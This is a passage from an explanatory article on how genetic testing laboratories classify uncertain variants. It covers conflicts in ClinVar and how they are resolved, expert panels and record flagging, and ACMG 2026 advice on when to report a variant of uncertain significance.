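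Populations outside Europe have more genetic diversity, especially in Africa, so a test finds more variants to judge. Laboratories also have less information for judging these variants, because the databases contain mostly European data and researchers have studied fewer families from elsewhere. Genomics England's *More diverse genomic datasets could improve equity in rare conditions diagnoses* (2026) announces a study of more than 29,000 people with rare conditions, which concluded that more diverse data could make diagnoses fairer and more accurate for everyone.

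Functional assays avoid part of this problem because they test every variant, whether or not it has been seen in a European. Dawood and colleagues applied assay data and ClinGen's rules to uncertain variants in BRCA1, TP53 and PTEN. Reclassification reduced the number of uncertain variants from 604 to 140 in the non-European group and from 480 to 145 in the European group, closing the gap.

They then removed one kind of evidence at a time to see which reclassified variants would become uncertain again. Assay evidence was essential for about 64% of the variants in both groups. Frequency data was essential for 21.6% in the European group and 7.0% in the other group. Prediction software was essential for 49.8% and 37.3%, respectively. Software trained mostly on European data may therefore be less useful for other populations. The analysis covers three of the best-studied genes and combines people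 from Africa, Asia and Latin America into a single group.

Ancestry may matter less once patients have an uncertain result. Pleasant, Boggan and colleagues (2025), in *Reclassification of variants of uncertain significance by race, ethnicity, and ancestry*, followed 932 people at risk of breast cancer at two centres in Michigan. Laboratories reclassified 19% of the uncertain variants in white patients, 23% in Black patients and 27% in Asian patients, but the differences were not statistically significant (p = 0.25). Across the cohort, 92% of the changes were downgrades.

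The study can't show that the rates are equal. It had only 56 uncertain variants from Asian patients, and after adjustment the odds that these would be reclassified could have been anywhere from slightly lower than for white patients' variants to three times as high. Still, there is no sign that variants from Black or Asian patients are resolved less often. These patients do start with more uncertain variants. About 15% of them had more than one, compared with 8% of white patients, so equal rates of reclassification would still leave them with more unresolved variants.

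## Why do laboratories disagree, and how are conflicts settled?

Two laboratories can classify the same variant differently because they have different data, classified it in different years, or interpreted the same evidence differently. They settle most conflicts when they compare their evidence, often by updating an old classification. In ClinVar, roughly 3% to 6% of variants with more than one submitter have a medically significant conflict, meaning one laboratory calls the variant pathogenic or likely pathogenic and another does not. Agreement does not prove that a classification is correct, because the laboratories may have relied on the same mistaken source.

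### How ClinVar displays a disagreement

ClinVar keeps each laboratory's classification as a separate record and combines the records for a variant into one summary. It marks the level of review with gold stars, which NCBI's *Review status* explains.

| Stars | What supports the summary |
|---|---|
| 4 | A practice guideline |
| 3 | An expert panel |
| 2 | Several submitters who supplied their criteria and agree |
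| 1 | One submitter who supplied criteria, or several who did and disagree |
| 0 | Only submitters who supplied no criteria |

ClinVar bases its summary classification on the records with the highest level of review, according to NCBI's *Representation of classifications in ClinVar*. If an expert panel has classified the variant, ClinVar gives the panel's class, and other submitters' records stay on the page but do not affect the summary. Without a panel or a guideline, ClinVar combines the records of every submitter who supplied criteria and leaves out the rest, however many there are.

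ClinVar reports a conflict when the records it counts fall into more than one of three groups: pathogenic or likely pathogenic, uncertain, and benign or likely benign. The summary then reads "Conflicting classifications of pathogenicity", followed by the number of submitters for each class. Suppose the second laboratory to find Joan's BRCA2 variant had posted it as likely benign while her own laboratory still called it uncertain. ClinVar would have shown a conflict, with one star and one submitter for each class. Once Joan's laboratory downgraded the variant, the summary would have read "Likely benign", with two stars.

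A variant also gets two stars when two laboratories both call it uncertain, so it can have a high rating while its significance is still unknown. Most variants in the archive have only one submitter, so their classifications cannot conflict.

NCBI has also changed what it counts as a conflict. Before May 2018, its summaries for each variant-disease pair counted "pathogenic" versus "likely pathogenic" as a conflict. Since June 2022, the calculation has included newer terms for low-penetrance variants and risk alleles. Counts from different years are therefore not strictly comparable.

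### How often laboratories disagree

Published rates of disagreement range from under 3% to 66%, largely because researchers count three different things. A five-class disagreement is any difference among the five classes, including one between pathogenic and likely pathogenic. A three-class disagreement is a difference between the three groups that ClinVar uses. A medically significant conflict is one between a pathogenic or likely pathogenic result, which doctors act on, and any other result, which they should not act on. This kind is the rarest and the most likely to affect treatment.

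The table is based on one in the 2023 review *Reasons and Resolutions for Inconsistent Variant Interpretation*. Where a cell has two figures, the second is the rate after the laboratories tried to resolve their differences. The row for four clinical laboratories uses the original counts from *Clinical Laboratories Collaborate to Resolve Differences in Variant Interpretations Submitted to ClinVar* (Harrison, Dolinsky and colleagues, 2017). The review gives the four laboratories' initial rate of medically significant conflict as 5%, but the original counts are 216 of 6,169 variants, or 3.5%.

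| Who classified the variants | Shared variants | Five-class disagreement | Three-class disagreement | Medically significant conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine laboratories in a research consortium, 2016 | 99 | 66%, then 29% | 41%, then 14% | 22%, then 5% |
| Emory's genetics laboratory and four others, 2016 | 293 | 57% | 33% | Not given |
| Centres for hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, 2017 | 112 | Not given | 20.5%, then 10.7% | 17%, then 9.8% |
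| Four clinical laboratories, 2017 | 6,169 | 37.7% | 11.7%, then 8.3% | 3.5%, then 2.0% |
| All ClinVar submitters, October 2016 | 27,224 | Not given | 19% | 5.9% |
| All ClinVar submitters, April 2017 | 49,242 | Not given | 22.2% | 4.3% |
| 41 clinical laboratories, April 2017 | 24,445 | Not given | 15.4% | 2.7% |
| The research consortium again, 2020 | 158 | Unclear | 29.8%, then 10.8% | 11%, then 4.4% |

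The review cites a five-class rate of 16% for the 2020 study as a sign of progress. That can't be a disagreement rate for the same variants at the same stage as the initial three-class rate of 29.8%, because laboratories that disagree on three classes also disagree on five.

Disagreement rates are much higher in the research consortium than among the clinical laboratories, but Harrison and colleagues point out that most of the variants in the consortium's first study lay outside the genes its members routinely tested. The large ClinVar comparisons better reflect what happens to ordinary patients, although they too leave out every variant that only one laboratory has seen.

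*Assessment of Interlaboratory Variation in the Interpretation of Genomic Test Results* (SoRelle, Pascual and colleagues, 2020) examined 22,676 ClinVar variants in 70 epilepsy genes. Of these, 72.3% had a classification from only one clinical laboratory, so they could not show a conflict between laboratories. Among the other 6,292, 47.4% had some difference in class, and 201 (3.2%) had a medically significant conflict. SoRelle and colleagues think some of the single-laboratory variants would probably also prove contentious if a second laboratory classified them. At the same 3.2% rate, these genes would have about 520 more medically significant conflicts that are still undetected.

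The number of known conflicts has grown with the archive. In April 2017, ClinVar had 2,121 variants with a medically significant conflict. By the time ClinGen had spent a year reviewing problem records, it had more than 28,000, according to *ClinGen Curation of ClinVar*, a conference abstract. The conflict rate has changed much less. In May 2021, it was 3.3% among variants that at least two clinical laboratories had classified.

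Conflict rates also vary by gene. *The Spectrum of Genetic Causes of Familial Hypercholesterolemia Phenotype* counted the ClinVar entries for three cholesterol genes in December 2025. Of 10,810 variants, 1,236 (11.4%) had conflicting classifications on the three-class measure. The rate ranged from 6.7% in LDLR to 16.6% in APOB.

### What a conflict means for a patient

A patient usually receives one report from one laboratory, so she may never learn that another laboratory disagrees. In *Conflicting Interpretation of Genetic Variants and Cancer Risk by Commercial Laboratories*, Balmaña, Digiovanni and colleagues (2016) used an online registry in which people who had taken cancer panels enrolled themselves and supplied their results. Of the 518 participants with a variant classified by more than one laboratory, 56 (11%) had a variant that one laboratory called pathogenic or likely pathogenic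 and another called uncertain.

The 11 percent figure is probably too high for patients in general. Balmaña and colleagues acknowledge that people who knew laboratories disagreed about their variant may have been more inclined to join the study. Their analysis also left out people whose only finding was in BRCA1 or BRCA2, and most of the serious conflicts were in one gene, CHEK2.

Conflicts are especially awkward within families. If Joan's sister used a different laboratory, it could classify their shared variant as likely pathogenic while Joan's laboratory classified it as uncertain. The sister might start intensive screening while Joan, who already has cancer, was told that the variant should not change her care. Either woman's clinician might be unaware of the other report.

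SoRelle and colleagues found 201 conflicts in epilepsy, 117 of them in genes where a genetic diagnosis can affect the choice of treatment. They suggest that laboratories mention known disagreements in their reports and that clinicians consider an expert second opinion before important decisions. Hospitals already use second reviews in pathology, where they change 1.5% to 6.0% of general diagnoses, so a 3.2% conflict rate is not unusual for medicine.

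### Where the differences come from

Old classifications are a common cause of disagreement, because they often predate the large population databases. In one analysis in the 2023 review, 3.6% of classifications from before 2014 were outliers among ClinVar's submissions, compared with 0.5% to 0.8% of later ones.

Laboratories also disagree because they hold private data. A laboratory that has tested a variant's carriers and their relatives may know that the variant does not follow the disease through a family, or that it occurs alongside another variant that explains the illness. A laboratory with only the published literature would reasonably classify the variant differently. Case details often stay unpublished because patients have not consented to their release.

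The 2015 guidelines leave room for judgment, so laboratories can disagree even when they have the same facts. They have set different limits, such as 0.1%, 0.5% or 1%, for how rare a variant must be for its rarity to count as evidence of harm. Some have counted software predictions of damage only when three programs all agreed, while others required agreement from four out of six. In one of the consortium's studies, laboratories applied 27 of the 28 criteria inconsistently. They differed most over whether a patient's symptoms were specific enough to one genetic disease, and least over variants that destroy the gene's product.

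Balmaña and colleagues compared the reasoning of four laboratories that had classified the CHEK2 variant I157T. All four had access to published experiments and studies of cancer patients, but their classifications ranged from uncertain to pathogenic. Two laboratories found the experiments convincing evidence of damage, while the other two saw no effect on the protein's activity or no clear link to cancer. Only one accepted the association with cancer as significant. The other three noted that the variant was more common in patients but also frequent in healthy people.

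Laboratories disagree about I157T partly because the five classes suit variants with a large effect. A variant that raises the risk of cancer slightly does not fit any of them well, so one laboratory may call it pathogenic with low penetrance and another uncertain or benign.

Some conflicts arise because laboratories classify the same variant for different diseases. A variant in GJB2 can be benign for a dominant form of hearing loss, which needs one faulty copy, and pathogenic for a recessive form, which needs two. Both classifications are right, but ClinVar's summary for the variant may list them as a conflict. In APOB, submitters had linked more than 60% of the variants to both high and low cholesterol, which *The Spectrum of Genetic Causes* calls a mistake.

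### Four laboratories compare their evidence

Harrison and colleagues studied how many conflicts would disappear if laboratories talked to each other. Four US clinical laboratories (Ambry Genetics, GeneDx, the University of Chicago's laboratory and the Laboratory for Molecular Medicine in Cambridge, Massachusetts) compared their ClinVar entries in January 2016. They disagreed on 724 of 6,169 shared variants by the three-class measure.

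The laboratories picked 242 of the 724 conflicts, giving priority to those that mattered most to patients. They shared their internal data, explained their original reasoning and then separately re-evaluated each variant under the 2015 guidelines. If they still disagreed, they discussed the variant again. They resolved 211 of the 242 conflicts (87.2%).

For 100 of the resolved variants, the laboratories recorded the reason for the original difference.

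| Reason for the original difference | Share of 100 resolved variants |
|---|---|
| One laboratory had used older classification rules | 36% |
| One laboratory had internal data that the other lacked | 33% |
| A laboratory had already changed its class but not updated ClinVar | 17% |
| The laboratories had used or weighed public data differently | 14% |

Laboratories could therefore settle 53% of these conflicts without exchanging data. One laboratory only had to apply current rules to an old variant or submit its existing classification to ClinVar.

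Laboratories usually settled medically significant conflicts by changing the more confident classification to uncertain. Of the 92 conflicts they resolved, 68 ended as uncertain, 23 as pathogenic or likely pathogenic, and one as likely benign. A patient whose report said "likely pathogenic" while another laboratory disagreed would have had about a one-in-four chance of keeping a pathogenic or likely pathogenic classification.

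The laboratories could not agree on 31 variants, and for 24 of them the conflict was medically significant. By then they all had the same evidence, so the remaining differences came from judgment. They disagreed most often about functional evidence (48% of the 31), such as whether an experiment was good enough to count, and about population data (45%), such as how common a variant must be before it is considered too common to cause disease. In eight of the 24 medically significant conflicts, one laboratory had used the "reputable source" criterion and another had not. ClinGen now advises against using that criterion.

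Each laboratory spent an estimated one to two hours per variant on the work. At that pace, two laboratories per variant would need 56,000 to 112,000 hours in total to review the 28,000 serious conflicts now in ClinVar.

### Asking the outlier to look again

To save time, the group next contacted only the laboratories that disagreed with the majority. Harrison, Dolinsky and colleagues (2018, *Scaling resolution of variant classification differences in ClinVar between 41 clinical laboratories*) started with 650 variants that had medically significant conflicts in April 2017. They kept the 244 that at least three of the laboratories had classified. For 213 of these, at least two-thirds of the laboratories agreed, leaving one or more outliers.

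Seventeen laboratories with outlying classifications each received a list of those variants and a request to re-evaluate any they had not already reclassified. They returned results for 204 variants and had reclassified 127 (62.3%), which resolved those conflicts. For 45 of the 127, the laboratory had made the change earlier but had not updated ClinVar. The request therefore led to 82 reclassifications, about half of the 159 variants whose class had not already changed.

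Some of these conflicts would have ended anyway. Harrison and colleagues followed 437 other variants that had serious conflicts but no majority, so no laboratory received a request. A year later, 106 of them (24.3%) no longer had a conflict. These variants are the best available comparison but not a fair control group, because almost all had only two submitters and so no majority to suggest which classification was out of date.

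Among outlying classifications, 74.6% of those from 2014 or earlier changed, compared with 51.5% of more recent ones. This difference is consistent with laboratories correcting outdated work.

The method was then extended to all 108 clinical laboratories that were submitting to ClinVar in April 2018. *Scaling the Resolution of Sequence Variant Classification Discrepancies in ClinVar* reported a preliminary resolution rate of 54.3% (150 of 276 variants). But the method cannot be applied to most of the serious conflicts, because 437 of the 650 (67.2%) in the 41-laboratory comparison had no majority to compare against.

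### Agreeing before anyone gets a result

The All of Us Research Program, a project of the US National Institutes of Health, aims to enrol at least a million people and offers participants results from their DNA. It reports only pathogenic and likely pathogenic variants in 59 genes for which doctors can act on the finding. Three laboratories write the reports, so without coordination two participants with the same variant could have received different answers.

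*Harmonizing variant classification for return of results in the All of Us Research Program* (Harrison, Austin‐Tse and colleagues, 2021) describes how the three laboratories and a fourth, which coordinates the process, dealt with conflicting classifications before the first reports went out. In July 2019 they pooled every classification in their internal databases for the 59 genes. They disagreed about whether to report 102 (0.9%) of the 11,849 variants that at least two of them had classified.

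They went through the 102 in stages. In eight, the laboratories had assessed the variant for different diseases. In RYR1, for instance, one laboratory had judged a variant for a dangerous reaction to anaesthetics, which the programme reports, while another had judged it for a muscle disease that the programme does not report. For each of the other 94, one laboratory re-evaluated the variant first, usually the one with the oldest classification or the only one that disagreed with the rest. This settled 40. For the remaining 54, that laboratory shared its reasoning and evidence, and the others re-evaluated the variant in turn until everyone agreed.

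The programme resolved all 102 differences, with 44 variants (43.1%) judged reportable and 58 not. The four laboratories in the 2017 project had failed to agree on 31 of 242. The programme had a stronger reason to agree, because it could not send out two conflicting answers. Gene-specific rules from expert panels also helped with 18 of the last 54. The 100% agreement therefore reflects the programme's commitment to reaching a single answer as much as the strength of the evidence.

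The starting rate of 0.9% was also low partly because two of the four laboratories had already aligned their classifications in these genes for another research programme. In that programme, they had disagreed on 2.7% of shared variants in 2016.

### Expert panels

ClinGen's panels take on variants that laboratories cannot settle among themselves. According to Riggs, ClinGen had more than 120 expert panels of all kinds in April 2026, with over 2,700 contributors from 76 countries. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has reviewed how the variant panels work and accepts their classifications as evidence when a company seeks approval for a genetic test. The FDA's *Genetic Database Recognition Decision Summary for ClinGen Expert Curated Human Variant Data* describes the procedure.

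A panel first sets limits that suit its own genes. ClinGen's panel for inherited heart-muscle disease lowered the threshold for calling a variant benign on population frequency alone from 5% to 0.1%, because these diseases are so rare that even a variant with a frequency of 1% would be too common to cause them. The panel also required 15 unrelated patients with the variant for strong evidence, 6 for moderate and 2 for supporting. It then tested its rules on variants whose classification was already known and submitted the rules to ClinGen for approval.

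For each variant, trained curators collect the evidence and software calculates a provisional class from the panel's rules. At least two people review every variant, and the full panel discusses it if they disagree or have doubts about a criterion. The panel can override the calculated class if it documents why. A classification needs at least a majority vote. Without one, the panel leaves the variant unclassified or picks the more cautious option, such as uncertain instead of likely pathogenic.

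Panels must re-evaluate uncertain and likely pathogenic variants every two years. If a laboratory later posts a classification that seriously conflicts with a panel's, the panel has three months to contact the laboratory, exchange evidence and re-evaluate the variant. A panel that falls behind on its re-evaluations may lose its status.

*Development of RS1-specific ACMG/AMP variant classification criteria with pilot variant curation* reports that when a panel tested its new rules for RS1, a gene linked to an inherited disease of the retina, the ClinVar class changed for 21 of 54 variants. Most changes were small. Seven moved a variant between neighbouring classes such as pathogenic and likely pathogenic, and five replaced a mixed label with a single one. Two variants dropped from likely pathogenic to uncertain, one moved from likely benign to uncertain, and the panel settled two open conflicts.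 Four variants that had no classification received one.

When an expert panel classifies a variant, ClinVar's summary shows the panel's classification even if other laboratories keep theirs. Readers get a single answer from people who know the gene, and can see any remaining disagreement only in the individual records. Panels work too slowly to settle every conflict. More than 28,000 variants have serious conflicts, over twice as many as the panels had classified in total by June 2025.

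### Flagging outdated records

Many conflicts don't need a panel, because one of the records is plainly out of date or gives no evidence. ClinVar's staff do not correct submitters' classifications, and some submitters no longer update theirs. In September 2023, NCBI's *ClinVar partners with ClinGen* announced a procedure that excludes such a record from the variant's overall classification without deleting it. *ClinGen Curation of ClinVar* and NCBI's *Curation in ClinVar* describe the steps.

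1. ClinGen's curators choose records to review. They start with medically significant conflicts and with laboratories that contradict themselves, and anyone can nominate a record.
2. A curator marks a record as a candidate for flagging and selects one of 11 standard reasons, with an optional comment. If the variant needs expert review, the curator leaves the record alone.
3. ClinGen sends its candidates to ClinVar once a month, and ClinVar emails each submitter with the reason.
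4. The submitter has 60 days to update the record or object.
5. If the submitter does neither, ClinVar flags the record. It stays visible but no longer counts towards the summary.
6. The submitter can still update the record at any time. This removes the flag, because a flag applies only to one version of a record.

In its first year the project reviewed more than 11,000 records on over 9,000 variants. ClinVar flagged 4,020 records from 320 submitters, affecting 3,285 variants. It flagged 84% of these because they were outliers, outdated or short of evidence, and most had at least two of these faults. Another 13% listed a variant as harmful in a gene whose link to the disease ClinGen considers weak or refuted.

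*ClinGen Curation of ClinVar* reports that flagging resolved 82% of conflicting variants. This must mean 82% of the conflicts among variants with flagged records, since only 3,285 variants had flagged records and the archive held 28,000 conflicting variants. If so, the project settled at most about 2,700 conflicts in its first year, just under a tenth of the total.

Submitters questioned only 22 flagged records, and ClinVar removed six flags as a result. These low numbers are reassuring, but they probably underestimate the curators' errors. Submitters had updated 29% of the flagged records, which suggests they accepted the criticism. Most of the other 71% received no response, and a laboratory that has closed or stopped maintaining its entries will not object to a mistaken flag.

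In a trial with three expert panels, flagging could address the cause of roughly half of the conflicts in a few minutes per variant, whereas a full panel review takes many hours. The panels could then spend their time on variants that have real evidence on both sides.

NCBI also flags some records automatically. Laboratories sometimes submit an updated classification as a new record instead of replacing the old one, which can make a laboratory appear to disagree with itself.

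### Thirty variants and identical evidence

Even when laboratories share data and remove old records, one cause of conflict remains, because people apply the same rules differently. The pilot of SVC v4.0 tested how much the draft rules would reduce these differences. Biesecker and colleagues gave curators 30 variants, along with the clinical data, the disease's prevalence and the other background information. On average, 26 curators classified each variant.

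On the three-class measure, more than 90% of curators agreed on 28 of the 30 variants. The exceptions were a nonsense variant, on which 86% agreed, and a deletion that removes part of a protein but leaves the rest readable. Of 26 curators, 16 called the deletion likely pathogenic, as the organisers expected, and 10 called it uncertain. Agreement was lower when the pilot also counted the subclasses VUS-high, VUS-mid and VUS-low, falling below 80% on four variants.

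These rates are high, but they can't be compared directly with the disagreement rates in ClinVar. The organisers chose the variants to test particular parts of the rules, and the curators did not have to find the evidence themselves. The pilot's design removed missing data and outdated work, the causes of most of the conflicts that laboratories resolved in the 2017 project.

Curators who agreed on a class did not always think it was correct. All the curators classified a missense variant with −1 point from predictive data as "likely benign", as the draft requires, but 42% of them rejected that class. In ClinVar, those 26 classifications would appear as complete agreement, with no sign of the objections.

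Every curator accepted the class of six variants, and only one or two objected to the class of another 14. The objections were therefore concentrated in a few places where the rules may need to change. A pilot that measured only agreement would have missed those places.

### Does agreement show that a class is correct?

Agreement between laboratories makes a classification more certain only if they relied on different evidence. Suppose two laboratories each give a variant a 90% probability of being pathogenic. On the points scale, each has found evidence that multiplies the odds by 81, from 1:9 to 9:1. If they used entirely different evidence, combining it would raise the odds to 729:1, or 99.9%. If they read the same papers and searched the same databases, the probability would stay at 90%. ClinVar gives the variant two stars in both cases.

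Laboratories use the same population databases and often the same prediction programs, and they can read each other's entries in ClinVar. If one laboratory classified a variant, a second used the "reputable source" criterion to rely on that classification, and a third relied on both, ClinVar would display three matching classifications based on one laboratory's work.

Shared sources can be wrong for a long time. *GDC*, a project that combined several databases to study hearing loss, found 640 variants that a widely used catalogue of published mutations listed as disease-causing or possibly so, but that the project classified as benign or likely benign. Of these, 467 were too common to be likely causes of hearing loss. Laboratories that relied on the catalogue's labels would have agreed with one another about these variants despite the errors. The misdiagnoses of hypertrophic cardiomyopathy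 in Black Americans had a similar cause, since laboratories that trusted the original studies repeated their error.

The outlier method has a related weakness, because it asks only the minority to reconsider. Harrison and colleagues say that they chose it for efficiency and that the majority classification is "not necessarily more accurate". They also argue that laboratories were not simply conforming, since more than a third of the outlying classifications did not change. That shows conformity was not automatic, but a laboratory that knows it is alone may still be more inclined to agree with the majority on a borderline variant.

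In 41 of the cases, the outlier classification was the most recent. Some of those laboratories may have seen new evidence that the others had not yet reviewed, in which case it would have been better to ask the majority to re-evaluate. The All of Us laboratories partly avoided this problem by often starting with the oldest classification, whether or not it was in the majority. Researchers could measure the majority's influence by asking some outlier laboratories to re-evaluate a variant without telling them how others had classified it. If these laboratories changed their classifications as often as those that were told, the majority had little influence.

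Flagging gives a lone laboratory better protection, because ClinGen's reasons for flagging outliers require that a record lack evidence for its claim as well as disagree with the others. A laboratory that is right before everyone else can keep its classification in the count by documenting its evidence.

Laboratories can also agree that a variant is uncertain when their combined data would be enough to classify it. *Rapid communication of efforts to resolve differences or update variant interpretations* (Rehm, 2018) describes two laboratories that had both classified a variant as uncertain. A pregnant woman whose fetus had the variant contacted them, and they exchanged details of their cases, which together were enough to reclassify it as likely benign. The family continued the pregnancy without that worry. ClinVar had never listed the variant as a conflict, so nothing in the archive would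 have prompted the laboratories to compare their data.

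## Should an uncertain result be reported, and who acts on it?

The pregnant woman could prompt two laboratories to compare their cases only because she had been told about the variant. But a patient or her surgeon can misread an uncertain result. In its 2026 statement, the ACMG advises laboratories to report a VUS when a patient has symptoms that the variant might explain, and generally not to report one when the person is healthy. Doctors should not base treatment on a VUS alone. In the largest recent study, women with an uncertain result received much the same care as women with a negative one, but some smaller studies found more breast removals after an uncertain result.

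### What a report can gain and lose

Reporting a variant of uncertain significance lets the patient, relatives, the clinic and researchers look for the evidence needed to classify it.

Reporting an uncertain result can worry the patient, create work for the clinic, and lead someone to treat a harmless variant as the cause of a disease. A clinician may also dismiss a variant that later proves harmful. Most reclassified variants move towards benign, so most follow-up will not find the cause of an illness.

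### When to report under the 2026 statement

In the ACMG statement, Mighton and colleagues distinguish tests by what prompted them. In symptomatic testing, which is prompted by signs or symptoms of a disease, laboratories should report a VUS that relates to the reason for the test, whether the patient is an adult, a child, a fetus or someone who has died.

Laboratories should generally leave a VUS out of the report when they test people without signs or symptoms. Such testing includes screening the public for cancer or heart risk, sequencing healthy newborns, and testing one person as a possible carrier before pregnancy. The same advice applies to secondary findings, which are results unrelated to the reason for the test.

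When a patient has symptoms, whether to report a VUS depends partly on how well the gene matches them. A laboratory that reads all of the patient's genes should omit or play down a VUS in a gene that matches poorly. For a panel that covers one kind of disease, the laboratory can assume that the clinician ordered the test because of symptoms, and report every VUS. If the disease requires two faulty copies of a gene and the patient has only one VUS in it, the laboratory may omit the variant unless the gene matches the symptoms very well.

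Joan's healthy sister has a family history but no symptoms, so she falls between the two groups. Mighton and colleagues advise laboratories to consider reporting a VUS to such a person if the family history strongly suggests a genetic cause and the gene is relevant to it. They also suggest that laboratories offer cancer panels in two versions, one with uncertain results and one without, because clinicians order the same panels for sick and healthy people.

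The exceptions for other healthy people apply only to VUS-high variants.

| Test | When a laboratory could report a VUS-high |
|---|---|
| Carrier screening before or during pregnancy | The reproductive partner has a pathogenic or likely pathogenic variant in the same gene |
| Population screening | Doctors can do a great deal about the disease |
| Drug-response testing | The gene affects the risk of a severe toxic reaction |
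| Prenatal testing | The symptoms are hard to see before birth and the family has decisions to make |
| Newborn screening | The baby's other copy of the gene has a pathogenic or likely pathogenic variant, and another test can confirm the disease |

All five require education before the test, explicit consent and genetic counselling. Mighton and colleagues do not recommend reporting when both partners have only a VUS in the same gene.

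British laboratories are more cautious even with patients who have symptoms. According to Izatt (2025), *Genomic testing for RET in the clinic*, they consider reporting a VUS only if the evidence for harm is already strong and further evidence might move the variant to likely pathogenic or pathogenic. Most laboratories elsewhere report VUS in such diagnostic tests. A British patient with Joan's variant might therefore never hear of it. That would spare her a worrying and probably irrelevant result, but it would also remove a reason to test her relatives.

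### Why the reason for the test matters

Mighton and colleagues say that the prior probability of a variant being pathogenic in each testing situation strongly guided their advice. Under the points system, a variant with 4 points, the bottom of the VUS-high range, has a 68% probability of being pathogenic with the usual prior of 10%, but 46% with a prior of 4.41%, the estimate for rare missense variants in a population database. With the same change in prior, a VUS-low variant with 1 point falls from 19% to 9%, just below the line between uncertain and likely benign.

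Laboratories give a variant the same class whether the person carrying it is sick or healthy, but they consider the difference when deciding whether to report it. A laboratory that sequenced healthy people and reported everything would send each of them two dozen or more uncertain results. There is also little evidence for resolving those results in a healthy person with no affected relatives, because there is no disease to track through the family.

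In carrier screening, the decision to report a VUS depends on more than the prior probability that it is pathogenic. Mighton and colleagues acknowledge that a partner's pathogenic variant does not make the other partner's VUS any more likely to be harmful. It does raise the risk to their children if the VUS is harmful. When each parent has one faulty copy of a gene for a recessive disease, each child has a one-in-four chance of inheriting both. If the VUS has a 68% probability of being pathogenic, each child therefore has a 17% risk of the disease, compared with almost none if the partner had two working copies.

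### What 828 people thought of the rules

The ACMG working group asked for feedback on its draft recommendations in a survey from June to November 2024. Professional societies and patient organisations circulated it, and 828 people in 43 countries replied. Clinicians made up 47.5% of respondents, laboratory staff 41.8%, and patients or staff of patient organisations 4.3%.

Most respondents agreed with the recommendations for every testing situation except chromosomal microarrays used after birth. These tests look for missing or extra stretches of DNA. Only 46.2% agreed that laboratories should leave out uncertain microarray findings unrelated to symptoms or family history, and 33.5% disagreed. Laboratories have traditionally reported uncertain findings from these tests whatever the reason for the test, partly because large missing or extra stretches were more common in patients than in healthy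 people.

Patient representatives generally wanted laboratories to report VUS in more situations than clinicians or laboratory staff did. Mighton and colleagues interpret this as demand for detailed genetic information even when it is uncertain. They would accept laboratories letting healthy people opt in to uncertain results, or patients with symptoms opt out, in rare cases. But they consider the extra counselling and customised tests this would require impractical for most laboratories. Most survey respondents also opposed letting patients opt out.

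The patient group included only 36 people, whom the working group reached through advocacy organisations, so they were probably more engaged than the average patient. Respondents also chose to take part, and 62.1% worked or lived in the United States. The survey measured agreement with existing proposals, which tends to produce more support than an open question would. It also can't show whether patients do better when they receive uncertain results.

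### Four ways to design the report

Laboratories that report VUS still have to decide how prominent to make them.

| Design | What the clinician reads | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| One label | "Uncertain significance" for every VUS | It is simple | A variant with a 15% probability of harm looks the same as one with 80% |
| Subclass terms | VUS-high, VUS-mid or VUS-low | Clinicians can see which variants deserve follow-up | Some may treat VUS-high as a diagnosis |
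| Separate section or supplement | The likeliest explanations first, with the rest in a list | The information stays available without dominating the report | Clinicians may overlook a variant that later matters |
| VUS-low left out | Only VUS-high and VUS-mid variants | Patients receive fewer uncertain results | The patient doesn't know that the variant exists |

Mighton and colleagues strongly recommend using subclass terms and explaining them. They also suggest moving VUS-low variants into a separate section, or omitting them from tests that rarely find a cause, such as most tests for inherited cancer. More than 60% of the survey's respondents supported subclass terms and separate sections.

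Four laboratories have used subclasses for 10 to 15 years, but they report them differently. Baylor Genetics leaves VUS-low variants off its hereditary cancer reports unless the clinician asks for them, and gives the others a single uncertain label. Labcorp uses subclass wording in some diagnostic tests, including those for hereditary cancer, but combines the subclasses in carrier screening. The Laboratory for Molecular Medicine in Massachusetts includes subclass wording in the evidence summary of every report that contains a VUS. Quest Diagnostics adds subclass wording and a diagram to reports from its Athena Diagnostics laboratory, and was extending the wording to its other tests in 2024.

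The kind of test already strongly affects what patients see. In a comparison that included Quest and the Laboratory for Molecular Medicine, 22% of the uncertain variants on panel reports were VUS-low. Reports from exome and genome sequencing, for which laboratories select variants that fit the patient's symptoms, contained no VUS-low variants.

The main argument for leaving VUS-low variants out of reports is that none at these laboratories were reclassified as pathogenic or likely pathogenic. But the SVC v4.0 draft defines VUS-low more broadly than these laboratories did, so a laboratory that adopted the draft and omitted VUS-low variants would also omit variants that nobody has studied. Such variants are probably more common in patients whose ancestry is poorly represented in the databases. Mighton and colleagues argue that subclasses could help these patients by making a VUS-high easier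 to notice among less important variants. This supports labeling VUS-low variants more strongly than it supports omitting them.

### Who gathers the missing evidence

A laboratory can rarely resolve a VUS on its own. Mighton and colleagues encourage laboratories to name the step that could change the class, such as testing both parents when proof of a de novo change would be enough to reclassify the variant, and to ask clinicians to send back their findings. Izatt describes this process for RET, a gene whose harmful variants can cause an inherited thyroid cancer. The laboratory lists useful investigations in its report, a clinical genetics service helps test affected relatives, and the laboratory issues an updated report if the new evidence resolves the classification.

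Clinicians can also help before the test by describing the patient's symptoms and family history in detail. Without this information, a laboratory may have to report more variants to avoid missing one that matters.

Few clinics have time to follow up every VUS, so Mighton and colleagues suggest giving priority to VUS-high variants. They accept that fewer VUS-low variants may be reclassified as likely benign, and consider shared data and more diverse population databases the most cost-effective way to resolve them. Laboratories should therefore post the variants they find to ClinVar, including those they leave off the patient's report.

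### Have doctors treated uncertain variants as harmful?

Striking evidence of misuse comes from the early years of panel testing. Kurian, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Gaps in Incorporating Germline Genetic Testing Into Treatment Decision-Making*, surveyed women in Georgia and Los Angeles diagnosed with breast cancer in 2014 or 2015, and then their surgeons. Of the 377 surgeons who replied, half of those with 20 or fewer new breast cancer patients a year said they managed a BRCA VUS the same way as a harmful BRCA mutation, as did a quarter of those with more than 50.

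Of the patients, 666 had taken a genetic test, and only about half of those had discussed the result with a genetic counsellor. Kurian and colleagues estimated the probability that a typical patient (white, over 50 and privately insured) would have both breasts removed.

| Test result | Women at higher risk of a harmful variant before the test | Women at average risk before the test |
|---|---|---|
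| Harmful mutation | 80% | 85% |
| VUS | 43% | 51% |
| No mutation | 34% | 42% |

The 51% is less alarming given that 42% of comparable women had the same operation after a negative result. The uncertain result can explain at most the nine-point difference. Only about 60 women reported a VUS, so that difference could easily be due to chance.

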